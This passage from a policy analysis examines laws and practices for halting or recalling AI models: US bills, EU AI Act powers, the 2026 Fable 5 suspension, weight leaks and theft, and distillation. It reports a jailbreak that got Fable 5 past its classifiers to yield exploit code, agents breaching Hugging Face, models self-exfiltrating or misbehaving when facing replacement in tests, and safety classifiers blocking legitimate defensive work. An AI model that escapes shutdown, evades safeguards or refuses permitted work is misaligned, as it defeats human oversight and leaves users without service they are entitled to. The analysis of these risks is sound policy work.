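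Before a final order is issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A person who wilfully violated an order could also face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The AI Kill Switch Act has a higher daily penalty but no criminal penalty, and the threat of prison might well deter an executive more than a fine would deter a large company.

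According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill explicitly applies this limit to the President. If Congress passed both House bills unchanged, a company under a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was unenforceable because the department had really acted on such a risk. The department would answer that it had responded to an incident that had already occurred. The limit protects only frontier developers, so it would not stop the police from seizing a thief's server under criminal law.

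### The models and people a section 8 order covers

Under Section 8, an order would also apply to any model made by modifying the original's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. A developer therefore could not escape an order by making a small change and renaming the model. The bill's examples of modification include fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with less precision so that they run on cheaper hardware), pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging with another model. An order would also cover models developed after it takes effect and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs.

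The order binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. It may thus apply to a stranger's fine-tuned copy without the stranger having any duty to obey it.

A cloud partner that serves the model under contract clearly acts together with the developer, and would have to stop once it knew of the order, even if it had not earned $500 million. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so an order suspending deployment would prevent the developer from supplying new customers. It is less clear that the order would bind a customer with a private deployment, because running files it already has may not count as taking part in the developer's deployment. The Secretary could try to cover existing customers by naming them in the order,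 but they could reasonably argue that they were acting on their own.

The order probably does not cover people who download an open-weight model, because they act independently of the developer, or people who steal one, because they act against the developer's wishes. It would probably bind a hosting platform that kept the files available for the developer after learning of the order, but it might not bind one that held copies uploaded by unrelated users.

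Orders might still reach some people who modify copies, because the bill counts the operations used in the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model. Under a literal reading, a small company that slightly fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would have produced a new frontier model, and might itself become a frontier developer subject to orders. The same would apply to a thief who fine-tuned stolen weights. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" such a model with the required computing power, and someone who supplied a tiny fraction of that power has a good argument that they do not meet the definition. Even if the literal reading prevailed, officials would need to find the thief before they could serve the order.

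Elsewhere, the bill does recognise theft, listing unauthorised access to a model's weights among the "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report. A report might persuade the Secretary that a catastrophe was impending, but the Secretary must find that the developer's own development, deployment or use of the model creates the risk. Suspending the developer's use could prevent a second theft while engineers improve security, but it would not affect the copy already taken.

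### The AI Emergency Button Act and the status of the three bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers that sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would let them decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Kennedy sought approval of the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was too open-ended and could affect ordinary software such as doctors' prescription tools. Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks.

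As Kennedy describes it, the bill resembles SB 1047 more than it does the two House bills. A requirement on sellers would not by itself bind a thief, or a stranger who runs a downloaded copy at home. It might apply to a developer that gives its weights away but sells access to a hosted version. The bill's definitions would determine what that developer would have to be able to switch off.

By early December 2026 none of the three bills had become law. Kennedy's had made no reported progress since Paul's objection. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of three AI bills then before Congress had a timetable for a vote. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck"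 session, before newly elected members take their seats in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which may help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on the day of its introduction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican who had not agreed to her changes. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, not the emergency orders. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan will depend less on Republican votes in the House. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and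 have to be reintroduced.

### The European power over general-purpose models

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Any request must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not include this condition.

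Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. The maximum is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers began to apply. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 has no revenue threshold, and unlike section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, it does not set an end date for a measure.

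The Article 93 procedure seems to suit a disagreement about safety measures better than an emergency. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. Article 93 has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, so the Commission could act only as fast as officials could assemble a case and hear the provider.

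No request to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model appears to have become public by December 2026. This is weak evidence about how the Commission is using its powers, because a provider might change or withdraw a model during the dialogue to avoid a formal request.

The order again goes to the company behind the model. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines this generally happens only if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. That threshold is close to the one in SB 1047 and would exclude almost everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Someone who steals a model does not become its provider merely by running it.

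The Act has a second route for AI systems. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system to be a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights can require the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. Operators include the system's providers, distributors and professional users. If a German company built a medical chatbot on a downloaded model, the German authorities could act against the company without involving the model's developer. Article 79 is more useful than Article 93 against outside copies, but only when a copy is part of a product that the authorities can find.

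The table compares whom each power could bind if the copy were not on the developer's own servers.

| Who runs the copy | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud partner, under contract | Yes, if it earned $500 million from the system | Yes, once it knows of the order | The provider under Article 93; the partner if it is an operator of a risky system |
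| A customer with a private deployment | Only if it sells access and earned $500 million | Unclear | Not under Article 93; national authorities can act if the customer is an operator of a risky system |
| An independent company hosting downloaded weights | Only if it earned $500 million from the system | Probably not | Not under Article 93; national authorities can act if the company is an operator of a risky system |
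| A hobbyist at home | No | Probably not | No |
| A thief | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Not under Article 93; otherwise only if the thief is an operator whom officials can find |

### What "return to the provider" can mean for a file

Article 93 uses the words "withdraw" and "recall" for models, but Article 3 defines them for AI systems. The Commission could apply the same ideas to models, and a court would probably accept that, since the words in Article 93 would otherwise have no clear meaning. The measures would be hard to carry out, because the definition of a recall was written for things that a customer can send back.

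The EU AI Act defines a recall as a measure aimed at returning an AI system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Return makes little sense for a file that the provider still has. The provider needs the customer to delete its copies, including backups, and to say so truthfully. A contract for a private deployment can require deletion and a signed statement, and give the provider a right to inspect. These measures work on customers who want to keep a good relationship with the provider, but they do not prove that no copy remains.

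Taking a model out of service is more realistic than deleting every copy. A hospital can stop running the model on its servers, and an inspector can check that it has stopped, even if the file is still on a disk. But the hospital can restart the model in minutes, so the recall lasts only as long as the hospital cooperates or someone keeps checking.

A provider can easily disable a hosted model, and recall and withdrawal then become almost the same thing because users have nothing to return. The provider of an open-weight model cannot disable copies that others have downloaded. It could remove its files from the download platform, ask large hosts to stop using them, publish a warning, and offer a safer replacement. Those steps might be all the Commission could reasonably demand, yet thousands of copies could keep running.

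A request under Article 93 concerns the EU market. A provider could satisfy a restriction by blocking European users while still serving everyone else, and Europeans could then try to reach the service through a foreign connection or download the files from a site abroad. A regional measure could still prevent much of the harm from a risk such as misleading medical answers to European patients. It would help less against a cyberattack, which an attacker could launch using a copy in any country.

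### What physical recalls recover

Physical recalls also leave many products in use. Their success depends heavily on whether the manufacturer can find the owners. In the United States, car makers can trace owners through vehicle registration records and mail them an offer of free repair. US government estimates have usually put the share of recalled cars that get repaired at roughly two thirds to three quarters. Most household products have no register of owners, so manufacturers rely on shops, websites and news reports. According to figures the US Consumer Product Safety Commission presented in 2017, owners returned, repaired or replaced only about 6 percent of recalled units in consumers' hands.

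These rates do not measure the remaining danger. Some owners throw away a recalled toaster without telling anyone, which makes the product safe but does not count as a correction. Others know about the recall and keep using the toaster because the risk seems small. Manufacturers also recover goods from warehouses and shops much more easily than from homes, so a rate that includes unsold stock can be high even when few buyers respond.

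Open-weight models are like household products because nobody has a list of the owners. A download platform may have account names or internet addresses, but one download can supply many machines, and a company with an account may have passed the file to its customers. Private deployments are more like cars, because the developer knows who received the weights. A regulator could require developers to keep a current record of those customers and the machines on which they run the model.

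The comparison with cars and toasters also depends on a fixed number of units. If a factory made 100,000 heaters and owners returned 60,000, at most 40,000 are still in use, and the number can only fall. If a developer persuades 60,000 of the 100,000 people who have a model to delete it, the other 40,000 can still make new copies, and so can anyone who receives the file from them. The developer therefore could not use the 60 percent response rate to calculate how many copies remain.

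The motives of the remaining owners differ too. Someone who ignores a heater recall usually endangers their own household and gains nothing from the defect, but someone who keeps a dangerous model may want it for the capability that led to the recall, and can use it against people who never had a copy. A recall that removed 90 percent of units would prevent most fires from a faulty heater, but it might leave working copies of a model with the few people most likely to misuse it.

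Unlike a heater recall, a model recall can also increase the number of copies, because a public warning that a model can, for example, design a pathogen would encourage some people to download it while they still could. Officials would therefore do better to have the main download platforms remove the files first and explain the reason afterwards. This would slow the spread of new copies, though honest users would have no explanation for a few hours.

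## When a halt reached every copy: Claude Fable 5 and other cases

On 12 June 2026, six weeks before the House bills appeared, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This forced Anthropic to take both models offline, and within about five hours it had cut off every customer in the world. It could do this because customers used the models as a service and had never received the weights.

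### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

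Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

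The government and Anthropic describe the next day differently. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

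The letter restricted transfers of the models but did not order a shutdown. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that Anthropic obtain a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He set no end date and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic did not need a licence to give citizens and lawful residents access inside the United States, but it did for other foreigners there. The law firm Steptoe explains that export law treats giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

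The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A company that checked passports at registration could have kept serving its American customers. But officials had demanded that afternoon that Anthropic take the models down entirely, so they probably did not mind the full suspension.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could name everyone who would use it. According to a source close to Anthropic in Herrera and Nolan's account, the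 government had already asked the company, several weeks before the June order, to end one global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his statement that a licence was "no longer required". In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises the letter for setting no criteria or procedure for reimposing them.

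Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July with a new classifier. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

### The legal authority and its limits

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require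 a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the government had never relied on these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

The method was quick because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials first.

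Critics doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. A foreign laboratory could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access might amount to a gradual transfer of the technology.

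The essay disputes this by pointing to how the regulations treat ordinary software. Computers run object code, which is translated from the source code that programmers write. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make model access a controlled release. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

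Export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to access to the model. Harvard Law Review's essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology, so Commerce would have had a stronger case for stopping Anthropic from sending the weights to a customer abroad. But the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, so they would probably not cover an open-weight model once its developer had published it. Commerce could use this power most easily just before a developer handed over the weights, and could do little with it afterwards.

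### How the cloud partners switched the models off

Customers could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's own website and API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered two routes, as AWS (2026) described at the launch. Anthropic operated one, Claude Platform on AWS, and could close it directly, while Amazon operated the other, Bedrock.

Developers normally cannot turn off their models on Bedrock themselves. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that belong to the Bedrock team and that the developer cannot access. If Amazon handled Fable 5 in the same way, Anthropic could not turn off Amazon's copy, so it met the definition of an outside copy. The halt reached Bedrock only because Amazon agreed to help.

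Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, according to a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown lists the update at 1:26 a.m. on 13 June. If the site uses Coordinated Universal Time, that was 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that Amazon had offered the model from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm before the suspension. So a letter from Washington to a company in San Francisco also stopped a service in Sweden within hours, and no Swedish authority had to act. This would have been much harder if a Swedish company had held the weights itself.

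Google and Microsoft customers lost access too, as shown by Anthropic's promise on 30 June to "re-enable" the models on their platforms, but less is known about how the two companies carried out the suspension. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft returned soon after Anthropic's own relaunch. Amazon restored access very quickly. Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japanese time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington) and found the model active in five regions instead of two.

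Amazon had announced only that it was revoking access. The speed of the return suggests that it kept the weights on its servers throughout, though it could have received a fresh copy overnight. A partner that keeps the files can easily reverse a halt, which helps if the order was a mistake. But an official who sees a service refuse requests cannot tell from that whether the files are still there.

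The halt was complete for customers, but Anthropic still had both models. Someone must have run Fable 5 during the suspension, because Anthropic tested its new classifier against the Amazon technique, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. The order allowed this because American staff needed no licence to work on the model inside the United States.

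Customers also kept everything the models had written for them between 9 and 12 June. If Fable 5 had helped an attacker write a working exploit on 10 June, the attacker would still have had it on 13 June. But the attacker could not have asked Fable 5 for another one, whereas someone with a downloaded model could have kept using it.

### What weaker models could still do

Anthropic argued that the halt had removed very little capability. It reran the tasks in the Amazon report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. In its view, the jailbreak had allowed routine defensive work that Fable's classifiers had blocked out of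 caution.

This is Anthropic's account of its own product, written while it was trying to get the product back on sale or just after it had succeeded. It has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. Spencer Fane also mentions an open letter in which more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. These were judgments about the report, not independent reruns of Anthropic's comparison.

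The government's side is harder to assess because it has disclosed less. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that carries out such assessments. S&P Global reports no findings from the evaluation. An anonymous official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic responds that the government had explicitly approved the release. Another anonymous official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos.

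That last point is the government's best answer to Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic's claims support it. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. A jailbreak that defeated all those safeguards would have given attackers capabilities that Kimi K2.7 could not. Anthropic stressed that nobody had found such a universal jailbreak, but thought someone probably would eventually. The comparison with weaker models is therefore good evidence that the Amazon report showed nothing new, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe to leave online.

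Noqta (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.7-Code on Hugging Face on 12 June under a permissive licence, and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026) gives the same date. Anthropic's post omits "Code" from the name but almost certainly refers to this model. So on the day Anthropic switched off Fable 5, anyone could download a model that, according to Anthropic, could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

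If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers still had access to the behaviour that prompted the halt. Everyone, including the people defending networks, lost whatever Fable 5 could do beyond other models. An order against one developer removes only that difference, so a government deciding whether to issue one should compare the model with the best open-weight models available that day.

The difference can also shrink quickly. Moonshot announced a larger model, Kimi K3, in mid-July, about five weeks after Fable 5 appeared, and later published Kimi K3's weights. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure skill at cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 may still be well behind on the ability that worried officials. But if an open-weight model caught up on that ability,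 keeping Fable 5 offline would no longer keep it from anyone.

### Ordinary retirement

Retiring an old model also makes it unavailable, but much more slowly. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, and Amazon allows more time on Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* sets an end-of-life date no earlier than 9 June 2027, after a "legacy" period of at least six months. A hospital or bank can use that time to test a replacement. On 12 June customers had a few hours at most, and many had no warning.

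Companies therefore give long notice because customers need it, not because models are hard to switch off. The same companies that allow months for a retirement switched off Fable 5 in an evening. Regulators could reasonably ask for a normal timetable for retiring old models and a tested emergency procedure that includes every cloud partner and a fallback for essential services. Amazon notified customers that other Claude models still worked, which may have spared many of them a complete outage.

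A retired model's weights stay in storage. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models, partly because some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, and models in tests had sometimes misbehaved when they faced replacement. The promise covers Anthropic's own archive and does not determine what a cloud partner does with its copy.

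A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained. Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, which it could not have done if it had deleted the weights.

A developer can therefore list a model as retired for years and still be able to restart it within hours. This is useful if the developer retired the model only because newer ones are better. If it withdrew the model because it was dangerous, the stored weights would need as much protection from theft as those of a model in service, even though they no longer brought in revenue to fund that protection. A regulator that wanted the weights destroyed would have to order their deletion explicitly.

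### An agent acting outside and a copy running outside

An agent can act on another company's computers without its weights being copied there, so OpenAI might have been able to stop its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 by shutting them down from its own systems.

An agent consists of a model and ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions. The model produces an instruction, such as a command to open a file. The software executes it and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next instruction. Only text has to pass between the two, so the model can run in its developer's data centre while the file is on a server in another country.

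Accounts of the breach describe agents entering another company's systems but do not describe OpenAI's weights leaving its own hardware. This does not prove that the weights stayed there, but if they did, OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping inference, which would cut off their instructions wherever they had been working. OpenAI would first have to realise that its own agents were responsible, and then stop every instance of the model.

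Stopping the agents does not undo what they have done. A program an agent started on someone else's server can keep running without the model, and a stolen password still works until its owner changes it. Hugging Face would have had to find and remove anything like this itself. An agent might also have given instructions to another company's model through an API, and that model would not stop when OpenAI's did.

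If an agent copies its own weights to an outside computer powerful enough to run them, the copy can keep choosing its own actions even after the developer turns off every server it owns. Investigators therefore urgently need to find out, after an agent escapes, whether any weights left the developer's computers. If none did, the developer can stop the agent and the victims can begin repairs. Otherwise, someone has to find the computer running the copy.

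## How copies leave the developer and what it takes to run them

Developers almost certainly create most outside copies of their models themselves, by publishing the weights or licensing them to customers. Others come from theft or from recipients who share the files without permission. The least documented route would be a model copying itself to an outside computer.

### Copies that developers hand over

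A developer that publishes its weights can no longer see how people use the model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic learned in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could ban their accounts because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A publisher of open weights could not have inspected the requests or banned the users.

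Running a model independently of its developer helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in to its systems in July 2026. The company tried to use Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running the analysis on its own infrastructure instead, using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. Z.ai could not have stopped the work by switching off its own servers, and a recall of GLM 5.2 that week would have meant asking Hugging Face to give up the model in the middle of its investigation. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that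 defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public API and private deployment under contract. In private deployment, the customer's security matters as much as the developer's. A thief needs only one copy, and a customer's staff may keep theirs on an ordinary file server even if the developer guards its own closely. The developer can forbid copying in the contract and sue a customer that breaks it, but a lawsuit does not bring back files that strangers have already downloaded.

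### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters (individual weights), on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and were approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone uploaded the files as a torrent and posted the link on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta never publicly named the source, who was probably one of the people it had approved.

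Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. On 6 March Meta asked the site to remove them, calling them unauthorised distribution, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta sent a copyright takedown notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a script that downloaded the weights from another server. GitHub removed the script the next day. By then a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had released software that ran a compressed LLaMA on a laptop.

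The companies that received the notices complied, and the notices probably prevented some casual copying, but they did not affect the torrent or the files already on people's disks. Meta told reporters that it still believed in its policy of releasing models to approved researchers, but in July it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. After that, few people had reason to want the leaked files.

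The leak from Mistral, a French AI company, came through a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's unpublished models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. He said the copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its source. Mistral did not demand its removal. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider giving credit, and the files stayed online.

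Hobbyists then converted the compressed files into a format suited to further training and merged them with other models. The watermark may have helped Mistral find the employee, but it gave the company no control over these derived models.

RAND was referring to both incidents when it wrote that there was at least one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta asked platforms to remove its files and Mistral did not, yet both models remained available. These leaks are an imperfect guide to an emergency recall because neither company treated its leak as an emergency. A government that feared a leaked model could be used as a weapon would press harder and contact more hosts, but the torrent would still have no owner who could be ordered to shut it down.

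### The record on theft

Intruders have stolen the weights of a commercial model at least once. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. The files of its image generator soon circulated by torrent, and hobbyists built new models on them. NovelAI had developed the generator from an already public model, so the theft caused a commercial loss but did not release a dangerous capability.

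As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The known incidents fall short of that. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They were sending requests to the model, and nothing in the report suggests that they had its weights. Anthropic could have stopped them by closing whatever access they were using.

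In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. An employee can take documents like these far more easily than model weights, because weights are much larger and fewer people need to handle them directly.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and not announce it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also notes that most groups behind such attacks go undetected for years.

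Researchers have observed models copying weights to other machines in controlled tests, usually with tools and permissions that made it easy, but there is no public record of a frontier model doing so outside a test. To copy itself out, a model, like a human thief, would have to read the weight files, send them out without anyone noticing, and find a computer that could run them. Ordinary use gives a model none of this access, since it can answer questions without being able to open the files that contain its own weights.

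### How well laboratories could resist

Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to identify 38 ways of gaining access to model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Because one weak point is usually enough for an attacker, they argue that a company has to defend against all of these methods. They also define five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

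| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should probably stop | Scale of a single attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access |
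| 4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | An operation that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, for a top-priority target | An operation that even those states mount infrequently |

The levels are rough. Experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. Nevo and colleagues intended the levels as a guide for security teams, explicitly not as a standard. They were still firm that in 2024 no company could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and they thought that developing and installing the necessary measures might take around five years.

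*OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (Daily Sabah) summarizes a December 2026 *Financial Times* article in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at RAND's level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify this. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, described both companies as below a "required" level 3, but RAND never required any level.

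The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 matters because protection against insiders begins at level 3. A company at that level should be able to stop most disgruntled employees from taking the weights, while a company below it might not. At either level, the weights would be exposed to a determined state. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same article, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers and called for cooperation with the government. OpenAI said it had several layers of protection and used AI in its defences.

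Better protection would slow the companies down. RAND's measures include keeping weights in a few closely monitored places, giving fewer people access to them, and making those people work through software that hides the files. At level 4, RAND adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave and encryption that protects weights while they are in use. Researchers who now open a model's files freely would have to ask a colleague for approval and wait. Newsit mentions the worry that such controls could delay new models while the companies are racing one another. Because the developer bears the delay while the public shares in the protection, companies will probably choose less security than a government would want.

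### Distillation

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, lets a competitor copy some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. The new model has different weights and may have a different size and architecture. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, though most of its experts were unsure how feasible the attacks specific to AI are. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

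In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Many of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which gave the companies worked solutions to train on. That month Google also described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI warned a US House committee the same month about resellers who help Chinese companies get around its restrictions.

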